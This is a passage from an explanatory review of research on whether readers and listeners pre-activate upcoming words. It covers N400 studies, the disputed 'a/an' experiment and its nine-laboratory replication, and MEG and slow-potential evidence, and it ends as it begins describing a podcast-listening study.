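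That preference must have come from "pilot". Listeners may have combined the noun and the verb to work out what a pilot would fly. Or each word may have activated its own associates, so the helicopter gained from both words and the kite only from "fly". Kukona suggests a third possibility, that "pilot" suppresses associates of "fly" that do not suit a pilot. The experiment does not distinguish between these accounts. Later visual-world experiments found that listeners anticipate different objects after the same verb depending on who is doing the action, but all three accounts could explain that too.

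### Palms, pines and tulips

Kara Federmeier and Marta Kutas, one of the discoverers of the N400, used no pictures in their 1999 experiment. People read pairs of sentences while electrodes recorded their brain responses to the last word. In one pair, the owners of a hotel wanted it to look more like a tropical resort. The second sentence began "So along the driveway they planted rows of…" and ended in "palms", "pines" or "tulips".

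Most people would expect "palms". Hardly anyone would expect "pines" or "tulips", and *A Theoretical Framework for a Hybrid View of the N400* treats these two words as having the same low cloze probability. Pines have more in common with palms, because both are trees, while tulips are flowers. Federmeier and Kutas (2000), in *The Brain's Language*, give a second example, in which Ann wants to serve her foreign guests an all-American dessert and goes out to the back yard to pick some "apples", "oranges" or "carrots". Oranges are fruit like apples, but carrots are not.

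Both kinds of unexpected ending produced a larger N400 than the expected one. But the N400 was smaller for an ending from the expected category, such as "pines" or "oranges", than for one from another category, such as "tulips" or "carrots". This reduction for "pines" was larger in more constraining passages, where readers more strongly expected "palms".

Federmeier and Kutas attribute the result to how people store meanings in long-term memory. On their account, a category is a set of things that share many features. Palms and pines, for instance, both have trunks and grow tall. A reader who expects "palms" pre-activates features of palms, some of which pines share. When "pines" appears, part of its meaning is already active, so it elicits a smaller N400 than "tulips" does.

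A simple calculation shows why the benefit should grow with constraint. Suppose that readers pre-activate each feature in proportion to the total probability of the words that have it. In a strongly constraining passage, the next word might have a 90% chance of being "palms", a 5% chance of being some other tree and a 5% chance of being a flower. Features of trees would then have an activation of 0.95 and features of flowers 0.05, which gives "pines" an advantage of 0.90 over "tulips". In a less constraining passage, trees might have a probability of 40%, flowers 30% and other things 30%. The advantage of "pines" would fall to 0.10. These numbers are invented, and memory is certainly more complicated, but the calculation reproduces the pattern that Federmeier and Kutas found.

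The calculation gives "pines" an advantage even if its own probability is almost zero. Like Forster's "verandah", the word can therefore benefit without any reader having thought of it.

### Could integration explain the result?

If the size of the N400 depended only on how well a word fits the passage once it appears, "pines" and "tulips" should have produced much the same response. Federmeier and Kutas describe the two kinds of unexpected ending as equally implausible, and neither pines nor tulips would give the hotel the tropical look its owners wanted.

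The effect of constraint is harder for this view to explain. Endings like "pines" were least plausible in the most constraining passages, where little except the expected word would fit. In a looser passage, such as one about planting something by a driveway with no mention of the tropics, "pines" would be quite acceptable. An account based on plausibility would therefore predict that "pines" elicits a larger N400 as constraint increases. Federmeier and Kutas found a smaller one, as an account based on pre-activation would predict.

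Defenders of integration can reply that people judge plausibility after they have read the whole passage and thought about it, while the N400 reflects the first few hundred milliseconds, when readers may have only a rough sense of fit. They may notice at first that a pine is a tall plant of the sort people put along driveways, and only later that it is wrong for a tropical resort. A constraining passage also gives readers more information about the kind of thing to expect, so a rough match with that kind could have a larger effect. On this view, the word elicits a smaller N400 because its features match the passage, and none of them had to be active before the word appeared.

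On this reply, it is unclear what "pines" matches, because the passage does not mention trees. If readers already had trees in mind when they reached "rows of", they had pre-activated features of the coming noun, and the reply fails. If they had not, "pines" must have brought trees or palms to mind after it appeared, and readers must have found that these suited the passage, all within about 400 milliseconds. The second explanation is more roundabout, but the experiment does not rule it out, because Federmeier and Kutas recorded the response to "pines" after readers had seen the word.

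The two explanations could both be partly right. Coulson and Federmeier's *Words in context* describes how classic models of comprehension separate a fast, automatic stage, in which people recognise a word, from a slower, more controlled stage that uses the result. Researchers who think the N400 reflects integration place it in the second stage. On the hybrid account that uses the hotel example, the size of the N400 instead depends on both predictability and plausibility. If that is right, the benefit for "pines" is evidence that pre-activation contributes to the N400, but the N400 in any other experiment could still partly reflect integration.

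### Later evidence

In 2002, Federmeier and colleagues repeated the experiment with spoken passages and found the same pattern in younger adults, so the effect does not depend on reading one word at a time from a screen. Federmeier reviewed this and related work in *Thinking ahead* (2007) and concluded that the brain uses context "to predict features of likely upcoming items" when it can, and that this ability appears to decline with age.

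Federmeier and Kutas also tested the two halves of the brain separately by showing the final word to one side of where people were looking, so that it reached the opposite hemisphere first. The benefit for endings such as "pines" appeared when the left hemisphere received the word first. When the right hemisphere did, the two kinds of unexpected ending produced similar responses. Kutas and Federmeier (2000), in *Electrophysiology reveals semantic memory use in language comprehension*, took this to mean that the left hemisphere in particular pre-activates the meaning of upcoming words, even though the strategy sometimes fails. This makes the benefit harder to explain by a general sense of how well a word fits, unless the two hemispheres also judge fit differently.

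Aine Ito and colleagues obtained a similar result with other materials in 2016. People read sentences such as "The student is going to the library to borrow a…", which ended in the expected "book", the related word "page", the similar-looking and similar-sounding "hook", or the unrelated "sofa". "Page" produced a smaller N400 than "sofa" both at two words a second and at a slower rate. "Hook" did so only at the slower rate, and only in sentences whose expected word had a very high cloze probability. Readers therefore seem to prepare a word's meaning more readily than its form. The objection about rough fit also applies to "page", which has an obvious connection with a library, but not to "hook", which has none.

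### Meaning features and specific words

Neither 1999 experiment is conclusive by itself. Explaining both results without pre-activation requires two unrelated assumptions, that the picture supplied the idea of a cake and that "pines" brought palms to mind only after it appeared. The hypothesis that people activate some of a likely noun's meaning before it arrives explains both results, as well as the greater benefit in more constraining passages. Altmann and Kamide's experiment supports the claim about timing, since looks to the cake could begin before the noun did. Federmeier and Kutas's experiment supports the claim that people activate meaning even without a picture.

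But neither experiment required anyone to have a particular word in mind. A listener who expected only something edible could look at the cake, and a reader who expected only a tree of some kind could respond more easily to "pines". The reader could have formed that expectation by imagining the driveway of a resort, without the word "palms" ever becoming active. The two experiments leave open whether readers also have the sound or spelling of "palms" ready. DeLong and colleagues took up that question with "a" and "an".

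## "A kite" or "an airplane": the test of exact words and its replication

English speakers say "a" before a consonant sound and "an" before a vowel sound. A reader who reaches "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly…" and already has the sound or spelling of "kite" in mind should therefore expect "a". If "an" appears instead, the next word cannot be "kite", and the reader can notice this before seeing any noun. The two articles mean the same thing, so they should be equally easy to integrate into the sentence. If readers respond differently to them, they had most likely prepared for a noun that needs one and not the other.

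This design avoids the main weaknesses of the 1999 experiments, because no picture supplies the answer and researchers measure the response before the noun appears.

### Grammatical gender in Spanish and Dutch

Researchers first tried the idea with grammatical gender. In Spanish, "a basket" is "una canasta", with a feminine article, and "a sack" is "un costal", with a masculine one, so someone who expects a sentence to mention a basket should expect "una". Nicole Wicha and colleagues recorded people's brain responses to Spanish articles that did or did not match the gender of the likely noun. Urbach, DeLong and colleagues (2020) summarise the results in *An exploratory data analysis of word form prediction during word-by-word reading*. In a 2004 experiment in which people read the whole sentence as words, a mismatching article produced a more positive voltage about 500 to 700 milliseconds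 after it appeared. In 2003 experiments in which a drawing replaced the noun, a mismatching article produced a more negative voltage, similar to an N400.

Jos van Berkum and colleagues reported a related effect with Dutch adjectives in 2005. "A big painting" is "een groot schilderij" in Dutch, but "a big bookcase" is "een grote boekenkast", because the adjective's ending depends on the noun's gender. In one story, a burglar was looking for a family safe, and listeners expected it to be behind a painting. Their brains responded differently to "big" when its ending did not match the word for "painting".

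The meaning of "basket" is no more feminine than the meaning of "sack", so a reader who had only the idea of a container in mind would have no reason to expect "una". These experiments therefore suggest that people pre-activate something about a particular noun besides its meaning. They do not show that people pre-activate the noun's sound, because its gender is a separate property. Nieuwland and colleagues also point out that mismatching articles do not always change the brain's response in the same way, and that researchers have found such effects only when the noun was very predictable.

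### The 2005 experiment

DeLong, Urbach and Kutas adapted the design to English, where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word. They used 80 sentences that led readers to expect a particular noun, some strongly and some weakly. Each could continue with the expected noun or with a plausible but less expected one that needed the other article, such as "a kite" or "an airplane". They balanced the materials, with the expected noun needing "a" in some sentences and "an" in others, so a general preference for the more common article could not explain the result.

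Thirty-two people read the sentences one word at a time, at two words a second, while electrodes at 26 places on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The articles' cloze probabilities ranged from 0 to 96%. For each article, the researchers averaged the voltage between 200 and 500 milliseconds after it appeared. They sorted the articles into ten bins by cloze probability (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), averaged the voltages in each bin, and correlated these averages with the bins' average cloze probabilities. They did the same for the nouns. At the vertex, the top of the head, the correlation between cloze probability and the size of the N400 was −0.79 for nouns and −0.68 for articles.

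The correlation for nouns confirmed what Kutas and Hillyard had found in 1984, and either integration or pre-activation could explain it. The correlation for articles was new, and DeLong and colleagues concluded from it that readers pre-activate specific words, including whether they begin with a vowel or a consonant, and do so more strongly the more likely the word is.

Even if the correlation is right, it does not show that each reader's pre-activation is graded. The voltages, like cloze scores, are averages over people, and each person may expect a single word. The experiment also does not separate sound from spelling. Yan, Kuperberg and Jaeger (2017), in *Prediction (or not) during language processing*, note that it had no words such as "uniform", which begins with a vowel letter but a consonant sound. Readers could therefore have pre-activated the first letter, the first sound or both.

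Nieuwland and colleagues counted 766 citations of the paper by 2018, and several major reviews treated it as decisive evidence that people predict words down to their sound. Some researchers cited it in support of the theory that people predict what others will say by covertly using their own speech production system. It also helped persuade researchers that the N400 reflects how easily people access a word's meaning and not only how easily they integrate it into the context.

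Other evidence, much of it unpublished, was less favourable. In a 2009 doctoral thesis, DeLong compared expected with unexpected articles in the same data, instead of correlating ten averages, and found no statistically significant difference. Nieuwland and colleagues mention at least three further unpublished data sets in which DeLong and colleagues found no significant correlation for articles. Urbach and colleagues, who include all three of the original researchers, acknowledge that they did not find the effect when younger adults read 3.3 words a second or when older adults read two words a second.

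### What ten averages can show

In the original experiment, 32 readers each saw 80 sentences, for a total of 2,560 responses to articles. Averaging these responses into ten bins leaves ten numbers, and this strongly affects the correlation.

Suppose that articles with a cloze probability of 100% elicit a voltage 1.25 microvolts more positive than articles with a cloze probability of zero, which is roughly the effect in the 2005 data. Suppose also that the voltage varies between trials with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts, for reasons unrelated to the article. This second figure is invented, but scalp recordings are noisy. Across single trials, the correlation between cloze probability and voltage would then be only about 0.04. If researchers sort the same trials by cloze probability into ten equal bins of 256 and average each bin, the noise falls by a factor of 16, the square root of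 256, to about 0.6 microvolts. The differences due to cloze probability remain, so the correlation rises to about 0.5, even though the brain's response to each article is the same.

A correlation among ten numbers is also very uncertain. Statisticians usually calculate an interval for a correlation *r* by first converting it to a quantity called *z*:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

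For a correlation of 0.68 (ignoring the minus sign), *z* is 0.83. With ten points, the standard error is 1/√7, or 0.38, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.09 to 1.57. This converts back to correlations of 0.09 to 0.92, the interval that Nieuwland and colleagues give. The true correlation between the averages could therefore be close to zero or almost perfect. The number of trials, 2,560, is not in the formula because the correlation uses only the ten averages.

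The bins also varied widely in size, from about 960 trials (37.5%) in the lowest, for cloze probabilities up to 10%, to roughly 100 (about 4%) in the highest. An average of 100 trials is about three times as noisy as an average of 960, but the correlation weighted them equally. Nieuwland and colleagues add that the analysis did not account for differences between readers in the size of the effect, which can make a chance result look significant.

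### Nine laboratories

Nieuwland and colleagues repeated the experiment in nine British laboratories, each of which tested at least as many people as DeLong and colleagues had. In all, 334 people read the 80 sentences, slightly adapted for British readers, at the original rate of two words a second. New cloze probabilities collected from British participants closely resembled the original ones. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance, so they could not choose an analysis after seeing which one gave a significant result.

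Nieuwland and colleagues first repeated the original analysis with ten averages, correlating cloze probability with voltage. A smaller N400 is a more positive voltage, so a positive correlation means that the effect is in the expected direction. At the vertex, the correlations for nouns ranged from 0.11 to 0.71 across the nine laboratories. The correlations for articles ranged from −0.72 to 0.23, and seven of the nine were negative. With only ten averages, a correlation must be larger than about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the conclusion about articles could easily have depended on which laboratory ran the experiment.

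They then analysed each trial separately, using a statistical model that allowed for differences between readers and between sentences. The table shows the model's estimates of how much the voltage changes as cloze probability goes from 0 to 100%. The figures for the 2005 experiment are the approximations that Nieuwland and colleagues used in their calculations. The researchers corrected for slow drift in the signal by subtracting the average voltage during the baseline, the period just before the word.

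| | Change in voltage (microvolts) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns, 2005 experiment | about 3.5 | |
| Nouns, nine laboratories, 100 ms baseline | 2.22 | 1.76 to 2.69 |
| Articles, 2005 experiment | about 1.25 | |
| Articles, nine laboratories, 100 ms baseline | 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.67 |
| Articles, nine laboratories, 500 ms baseline | 0.14 | −0.25 to 0.53 |

The effect for nouns was significant in every laboratory. The effect for articles was about an eighth as large and was not significant (p = 0.13). Its interval includes zero and small effects in the expected direction, but its upper end is only about half the original effect of 1.25 microvolts.

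Some of the remaining 0.29 microvolts may not be a response to the article. Nieuwland and colleagues found a similar pattern of 0.16 microvolts in the period from 500 to 100 milliseconds before the article appeared. Readers could not yet have been responding to "a" or "an", so this must have been noise or a leftover response to the previous word. The longer baseline corrects for more of this drift, and using it halved the estimate for articles.

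Another possibility was that the readers ignored the difference between "a" and "an". To test this, the same people read 80 short sentences in which the article was sometimes wrong, as in "David found an kite". In every laboratory, nouns after a wrong article produced a late positive wave, a common response to ungrammatical phrases. The readers therefore knew the rule and noticed violations. This does not show that they had used the article to revise their expectations, because the wave followed the noun.

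### Filler sentences and surprisal

Yan and colleagues commented on a preprint of the replication in 2017 and thought it too early to dismiss the original finding. One of their objections concerned filler sentences, which experimenters add to make the purpose of a study less obvious. DeLong and colleagues had used 116 fillers but had not mentioned them in the 2005 paper, so the replication had none. If readers often find that their expectations are wrong, they may come to predict less. A larger share of the articles were unexpected in the replication than in the original experiment, which could have weakened the effect. But the original readers saw more sentences in which a strong expectation failed, because half of the fillers ended unexpectedly. In one, for example, bakers sliced pizza instead of bread. Yan and colleagues accepted that the missing fillers could have changed the results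 in either direction.

Their other main objection was that cloze probability might be the wrong scale. If the N400 depends on surprisal, the difference between probabilities of 1% and 2% matters as much as the difference between 50% and 100%, because each is one bit. On the cloze scale, the first difference is negligible. When Yan and colleagues re-analysed the nine laboratories' data using the logarithm of cloze probability, the effect for articles was statistically significant (p = 0.015).

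This result is weaker than it looks because it depends on the baseline. Yan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.047 with a 200-millisecond baseline and 0.277 with a 500-millisecond one. DeLong and colleagues used the 500-millisecond baseline in 2005, although they omitted it from their paper, and it best corrects for the drift that began before the article. Cloze scores are also a weak basis for surprisal. A fifth of the articles scored zero, so Yan and colleagues had to use a standard formula to assign them a small probability, and surprisal changes most when probabilities are small.

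### The original data again

Urbach and colleagues re-analysed the 2005 data together with data from two later experiments in the same laboratory that used more sentences. The three experiments had 88 participants and about 12,000 usable trials in total. The researchers compared a statistical model that included the article's cloze probability with one that left it out, every 8 milliseconds at each of 26 places on the scalp, rather than choosing one period and one part of the scalp in advance. The measure they used for the comparison favours a closer fit to the data and penalises complexity.

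Including the article's cloze probability in the models made almost no difference to their fit during the second and a half before the article. From about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the article, models that included it fitted clearly better towards the back of the head, and articles with higher cloze probability elicited a more positive voltage. This timing suggests that drift did not cause the pattern, because drift should have produced it before the article as well.

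At one place near the middle of the back of the head, their estimate is equivalent to a change of about 0.75 microvolts as cloze probability goes from 0 to 100%. For the period from 200 to 500 milliseconds, which Nieuwland and colleagues used, the change is about 0.5 microvolts, within the nine laboratories' interval of −0.08 to 0.67. The two teams drew opposite conclusions, but their measurements are compatible with the same small effect.

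The re-analysis has weaknesses too. Urbach and colleagues describe it as exploratory, and they already knew the results of the three experiments when they began. Choosing the period in which an effect looks strongest also tends to exaggerate its size. In the 2005 data alone, the pattern after the article resembled the one in the combined data, but the comparison of models provided no clear evidence of an effect. The support came mainly from the later experiments. By the researchers' own analysis, the 2005 experiment was too small to establish the effect that made it famous.

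### "An old kite"

A tiny effect for articles could mean that readers don't have the sound of "kite" ready, or that they do but learn little from "an". Nieuwland and colleagues raise the second possibility themselves, noting that "an" does not rule out a kite, since the sentence could continue with "an old kite".

Yan and colleagues suggest measuring how far an article should change a reader's expectations about the noun with a quantity called Bayesian surprise, or relative entropy:

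Bayesian surprise = Σ P(noun | article, context) × log₂ [P(noun | article, context) / P(noun | context)]

The sum runs over all possible nouns. Suppose readers give "kite" a probability of 90% and "airplane" 10%, and the noun must directly follow the article. When "an" appears, the probability of "kite" falls to zero and that of "airplane" rises to 100%, so the Bayesian surprise is log₂ (1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits. This equals the surprisal of "an" itself, so surprisal can stand in for Bayesian surprise in this case.

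But Nieuwland and colleagues found that in large collections of English text, a noun directly follows "a" or "an" only about 33% of the time. Suppose readers expect another word to come first the other two thirds of the time, and that a fifth of those words (an invented figure) begin with a vowel sound. The chance of "an" is then two thirds of a fifth, or about 13%, if a kite is coming, and about 47% if an airplane is coming. When "an" appears, the probability of "kite" falls only from 90% to 72%, and the Bayesian surprise is about 0.2 bits instead of 3.3. Even a reader who had the sound of "kite" fully ready would then have little reason to react to "an".

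In the experiment, however, a noun always came directly after the article, so readers could have learned that "an" excluded the expected noun. One of the later experiments that Urbach and colleagues analysed included phrases such as "an orange kite", and it showed the clearest effect of the three. If readers respond to an unexpected article only because it rules out the noun, such phrases should have weakened the effect. The comparison is not conclusive, because that experiment also had twice as many sentences as the original experiment and differed in other ways.

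Readers might instead respond to an unexpected article because they had predicted the article itself. *Definitely saw it coming?* (Fleur, Flecken and colleagues, 2020) compared these two explanations in Dutch, where the words for "the" show the noun's gender but the word for "a" does not. If readers respond only because they had predicted a particular article, the gender of "the" should matter little when they were expecting "a". The study found evidence that readers both predict the article and revise their expectations about the noun. If the same is true in English, a response to "an" could come partly from expecting "a" in a familiar sequence such as "fly a", even if the sound of "kite" was not active.

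The Spanish article "una" needs a feminine noun even when adjectives come between them, so it can rule out an expected masculine noun at once. "An" does not rule out "kite", because the sentence could continue "an old kite". This difference may be why some gender experiments found effects where the replication with "a" and "an" did not.

### Combining the evidence

Gender effects are also hard to detect. Nicenboim, Vasishth and Roesler (2020), in *Are words pre-activated probabilistically during sentence comprehension?*, tested 120 readers of German, in which some articles show the noun's gender unambiguously. The less expected the article's gender was, the more negative the response, as pre-activation would predict, but the evidence was inconclusive. When they combined their data with publicly available data from other recent replication attempts, including those from the nine laboratories,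 they found a fairly clear but very small effect in the same direction.

Combining the data helps because individually inconclusive experiments can be informative together if their results consistently lean the same way. But the analysis mixes articles whose form depends on gender with articles whose form depends on sound. It therefore supports the claim that readers pre-activate something about the coming noun more strongly than the claim that they pre-activate its first sound.

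### Other tests of sound and spelling

Experimenters have also tested word form with words that resemble the expected one, such as "hook" in place of "book" in a study by Aine Ito and colleagues. *In the Words of Others* (Sala, Vespignani and colleagues, 2025) reviews later experiments in which DeLong and colleagues used the same design with different sentences. They found a smaller N400 to the similar words even at two words a second, a rate at which Ito and colleagues had found no reduction. In an earlier experiment, Laszlo and Federmeier had found a smaller N400 even to invented words that resembled the expected one.

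An invented word has no meaning that could fit the sentence, so integration cannot directly explain the effect. But a string such as "kote" could bring "kite" to mind after it appears, and "kite" does fit the sentence. This effect and the smaller response to "pines" are both easier to explain if the expected word was already partly active, but neither proves that it was.

Visual-world experiments test whether listeners who expect a word look at an object whose name sounds like it. Results have varied, but Sala and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis by Ito that found a small, reliable tendency to do so. These looks can begin before the expected word is spoken, but the picture again makes the task easier.

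Some researchers have looked for effects of word form in the brain's response during the first few hundred milliseconds after a word, before the N400 peaks. Nieuwland reviewed eight kinds of early response in *Do 'early' brain responses reveal word form prediction during language comprehension?* (2019) and concluded that the evidence was weak and inconsistent and urgently needed replication.

Sala and colleagues tested whether people prepare for the way a particular speaker will pronounce a word. They first introduced 48 Italian speakers to two artificial voices, one with a native accent and one with an invented foreign accent that consistently changed certain sounds, such as /p/ to /b/ at the start of a word. Participants then silently read sentences up to the last word, which one of the two voices spoke. In half of the trials, a picture of the speaker's face showed whose voice was coming.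 A participant who read "The carrot is the favourite food of…" could expect "rabbits", and seeing the speaker's face could also help them prepare for that speaker's pronunciation.

The difference in the N400 between predictable and unpredictable words was larger when people had seen the face, as expected if they had prepared the sound of the predictable word. In an earlier study by the same group, seeing the face had made people faster to recognise predictable words but not unpredictable ones. If the face had only helped listeners adjust to an accent, it should have helped with both.

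But the brain responses were more complicated than the researchers had expected, and they differed between the two accents. With the native accent, predictable words elicited a positive wave towards the back of the head, which was larger after a face. With the foreign accent, an early negative wave was smaller after a face and a positive wave was larger. Sala and colleagues identified these waves in an additional analysis after inspecting the data, so other researchers will need to confirm them. The conditions were also ideal for preparing a sound, because the predictable words had an average cloze probability of 94% and a technical error left 930 milliseconds between the last written word and the spoken one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can prepare a word's sound than that they usually do so at the speed of ordinary reading or conversation.

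### How large the effect probably is

The best estimates for "a" and "an" lie between about 0.1 and 0.8 microvolts, and most of the higher ones come from an analysis that could select the period with the strongest effect. A true value of about 0.2 to 0.4 microvolts, less than a fifth of the effect for nouns, would fit both the nine laboratories' results and the re-analysis reasonably well.

An experiment with 32 readers is very unlikely to detect an effect of this size. The interval from the nine laboratories implies a standard error of about 0.19 microvolts with 334 readers. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of readers, it would be about 0.62 with 32, and only an estimate above about 1.2 microvolts would reach statistical significance. If the true effect is 0.3, that would happen less than a tenth of the time, and the estimate would then be at least four times the true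 effect. The 2005 estimate of about 1.25 microvolts is what one would expect from an experiment that happened to reach significance when the true effect was small or zero. Researchers would need roughly a thousand readers to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 microvolts.

These figures undermine the claim that readers routinely pre-activate the first sound of the next word, in proportion to its probability, strongly enough to affect how they process "a" or "an". Theories that relied on the 2005 experiment for that claim lost their best evidence. The figures do not rule out that word form is sometimes active in advance. Readers may treat "an" as a weak clue, and the experiments with similar words and familiar voices suggest that form can become active when the context is constraining and there is enough time.

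The replication also does not weaken the evidence that people predict meaning, because neither of the 1999 experiments depended on the form of a word. Nieuwland and colleagues state that their results are not evidence against prediction in general.

The response to "a" or "an" is an indirect test of prediction, because it reveals a predicted noun only if readers use the article to revise their expectations. Researchers can instead look for signs of the noun in brain activity before the noun appears, as Wang, Brothers and colleagues (2023) did for both meaning and word form.

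## Brain activity recorded before the word arrives

Readers cannot integrate a word before they see it. If brain activity recorded before "kite" appears already contains information specific to "kite", the reader must have derived that information from the context. This inference does not depend on the disputed question of what the N400 reflects.

Half a second before "kite" appears, the reader's brain is still responding to "fly" and "a", which also make "kite" likely. If brain activity differs between sentences about to end in "kite" and sentences about to end in something else, the difference may be an early trace of "kite" or a response to "fly".

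### Comparing sentences that lead to the same word

Wang, Kuperberg and Jensen (2018), in *Specific lexico-semantic predictions are associated with unique spatial and temporal patterns*, used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. Twenty-six people read 240 Chinese sentences at one word per second. The sentences formed 120 pairs, and both sentences in a pair led readers to expect the same last word. In one pair, one sentence placed something "sleeping" in a crib, and the other was set in a hospital and had "newborn" just before the last word, so both led readers to expect "baby". At least 30 other sentences separated the two members of a pair. Only one member ended with the expected word, and the other ended with a plausible alternative, such as "child" instead of "baby".

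At any moment, the readings from all the MEG sensors form a pattern across the head. The researchers correlated the pattern during one sentence with the pattern at the same moment in another. If readers pre-activate "baby", the patterns should be more alike for the crib and hospital sentences than for the crib sentence and one about a bouquet of red roses. Between 880 and 485 milliseconds before the last word, the average correlation was 0.074 for sentences that led to the same word and 0.067 for sentences that led to different words. The difference was statistically significant and went in the expected direction in 18 of the 26 readers. Both correlations mostly reflect the brain's response to a word appearing on the screen, which all the sentences had in common, so the evidence for prediction is the difference of 0.007.

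The next-to-last word always differed within a pair, as "sleeping" and "newborn" do, so the response to that word does not obviously explain the effect. The researchers also compared 31 pairs of sentences that had the same next-to-last word but led to different last words with 43 pairs that had different next-to-last words but led to the same last word. If the effect came from the word on the screen, the patterns should have been more alike in the first group. They were less alike (0.063 against 0.072), although with so few sentences the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Readers were expecting more than just a noun or a verb. Sentences that led to different words of the same class had an average correlation of 0.068.

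These checks do not fully rule out the effect of a shared topic. Cribs and newborns both relate to small children, so brain activity might be similar in the two sentences because their contexts are similar. Wang and colleagues reply that the patterns were no more alike one word earlier (0.066 against 0.068), when readers had already seen much of each context. This is good evidence against an effect of general topic, but weaker evidence against an effect of the next-to-last word, because "newborn" could bring babies to mind by association, whatever the reader expected to come next.

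The effect also ended early. It began about 120 milliseconds after the next-to-last word appeared, was gone by 515 milliseconds, and did not return before the last word appeared nearly half a second later. Wang and colleagues could not say why. Readers may keep a prediction in memory in a form the sensors do not pick up, but if they simply held "baby" ready until it appeared, one would expect the effect to last until then.

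### Whether meaning comes before form

The experiment could not show whether readers had pre-activated the meaning of "baby" or its form, because the two occur together. Wang and colleagues suggested using words that share a spelling but not a meaning, and the 2023 study by Wang, Brothers and colleagues did so with electrodes on the scalp. Some of its sentence pairs led readers to expect words related in meaning, such as "bank" and "loan", while others led them to expect two senses of one written word, such as a financial bank and a river bank. Brain patterns were more alike for related meanings between 391 and 309 milliseconds before the word appeared, and for shared spellings between 53 and 8 milliseconds before it.

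The spelling result is especially useful because sentences about lending and sentences about rivers share no topic, so it is hard to see how responses to the earlier words could have made the patterns alike.

Angulo-Chavira, Castellón-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Hyper-speed meaning and form predictions*, looked for the same order in 31 Spanish speakers. Their 94 sentences ended in 47 nouns, two sentences for each noun, with an average cloze probability of 93%. They compared every sentence with every other (4,371 pairs) instead of building special pairs. At each moment, they used regression to estimate how much the similarity between two brain patterns depended on whether the expected words were identical, how close they were in meaning and how similar in spelling. They also made the next-to-last word of each sentence unexpected, so that readers would not be predicting that word instead.

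They found an early set of effects and a late one. The table shows how long before the expected word each set occurred, along with the earlier study's results.

| | Wang, Brothers and colleagues | Angulo-Chavira and colleagues, early | Angulo-Chavira and colleagues, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related meaning | 391 to 309 ms | 662 ms | none |
| Similar or identical form | 53 to 8 ms | 642 ms | 110 ms |
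| Same word | not compared | 632 ms | 38 ms |

In both studies meaning came before form, by about 300 milliseconds in one and 20 in the other. If listeners predict by running their own speech production system, as Pickering and Gambi propose, meaning should precede form by roughly 150 to 400 milliseconds, as it does when people speak. A gap of 20 milliseconds would fit theories in which activation spreads to meaning and form at almost the same time. Angulo-Chavira and colleagues suspect that the longer gap is an overestimate, because people process words with two meanings more slowly than other words.

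The shorter gap is also uncertain. The early effects lasted only 6 to 20 milliseconds each, but the researchers had filtered out everything faster than 30 cycles per second from the signal, and one cycle at that speed takes 33 milliseconds. Effects this brief are probably the peaks of longer ones that only just reached the threshold for significance, and noise can easily shift a peak by 10 or 20 milliseconds. The "same word" estimate also includes the contributions of meaning and spelling, so its later timing is not evidence of a separate stage.

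The same doubt about topic applies to the effect for meaning, since sentences that lead to "dog" have more in common with sentences that lead to "cat" than with sentences that lead to "truck". There is less reason to doubt the effect for spelling, but Spanish nouns that end alike often have the same gender, so the articles and adjectives before them may be alike too.

### Slow negative potentials

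Another approach tests only whether the brain is preparing for something, not which word the reader expects. In a 1964 experiment, people heard a click warning them of flashing lights, which they had to respond to with a movement. After the click, the voltage at the front and centre of the scalp gradually became more negative until the lights appeared. Psychologists have since found similar slow voltage shifts before many kinds of expected event. León-Cabrera, Hjortdal and colleagues (2024), in *Neurophysiological signatures of prediction in language*, review the shifts that precede predictable words and attribute them to pre-activation.

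In a 2017 experiment by León-Cabrera and colleagues, people listened to sentences that paused for one second before the last word. Some were highly constraining, like "Don't touch the wet…", which most people end with "paint". Others were much less constraining, like "There was nothing wrong with the…". A third group was nonsense made by swapping vowels, which gave listeners nothing to predict. During the pause, the voltage at the left front of the head was most negative after the highly constraining sentences, less negative after the less constraining ones, and least negative after nonsense. A 2019 version with written sentences gave the same result. It also found a slower negative shift over the front and centre of the head, which was already larger for constraining sentences by the fourth or fifth word.

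Li and colleagues found a similar negativity in 2017 without adding a pause before the last word, which could itself encourage people to guess. The negativity began at a verb that made a later noun predictable and lasted for the 1.4 seconds before that noun. In 2021, Grisoni and colleagues found that contexts that produced a larger negativity before the word also produced a smaller N400 after it, as one would expect if the negativity reflected successful preparation. They also traced part of the activity to visual areas when the expected word was an animal and to motor areas when it was a tool.

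The connection with prediction is less clear than these results suggest, because the potential is sometimes more negative when the next word is less predictable. Besson and colleagues reported in 1997 that a pause before the last word of a written sentence produced a larger negativity when the context was less constraining. Their constraining sentences were proverbs, which people may simply recall. *Probing Prediction‐Related Processes in Language Using an EEG Word Stem Completion Paradigm* (Chiu, Hubbard and Federmeier, 2026) reports an experiment without sentences, in which thirty people saw the first three letters of a word and silently completed it. Some of the 330 beginnings had an obvious completion, such as "sch", which 90% of people in an earlier survey had completed as "school". Others had many, such as "pre", which had drawn 48 different answers. About 600 to 850 milliseconds after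 the letters appeared, the voltage over the centre and back of the head was more negative the less certain the completion was, as measured by entropy. The task and the location on the scalp differ from those in the sentence experiments, so the results need not conflict, but a more negative voltage is not a general measure of how strongly someone expects a word.

The negativity also may not reflect the content of the prediction. León-Cabrera and colleagues describe a gambling experiment in which people won money only if three pictures in a row matched. When the second picture differed from the first, the negativity before the third became smaller. Players did not know which picture was coming in either case, but after a mismatch they could no longer win, so the third picture didn't matter to them. A constraining sentence might likewise make people attend more closely to the last word, or hold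 more in working memory while they wait for it. Grisoni and colleagues' finding about animals and tools is the best evidence that the potential reflects meaning, though contexts that lead to tools also tend to describe actions done with the hands.

### Predicting brain activity from the next word

The experiments described so far used carefully built sentences, usually at a slow pace. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, looked for pre-activation while people listened to a 30-minute story from an ordinary podcast, with no instructions to predict anything. The nine listeners had epilepsy, and doctors had placed electrodes on the surface of their brains to monitor it. These electrodes give much clearer recordings than electrodes on the scalp.

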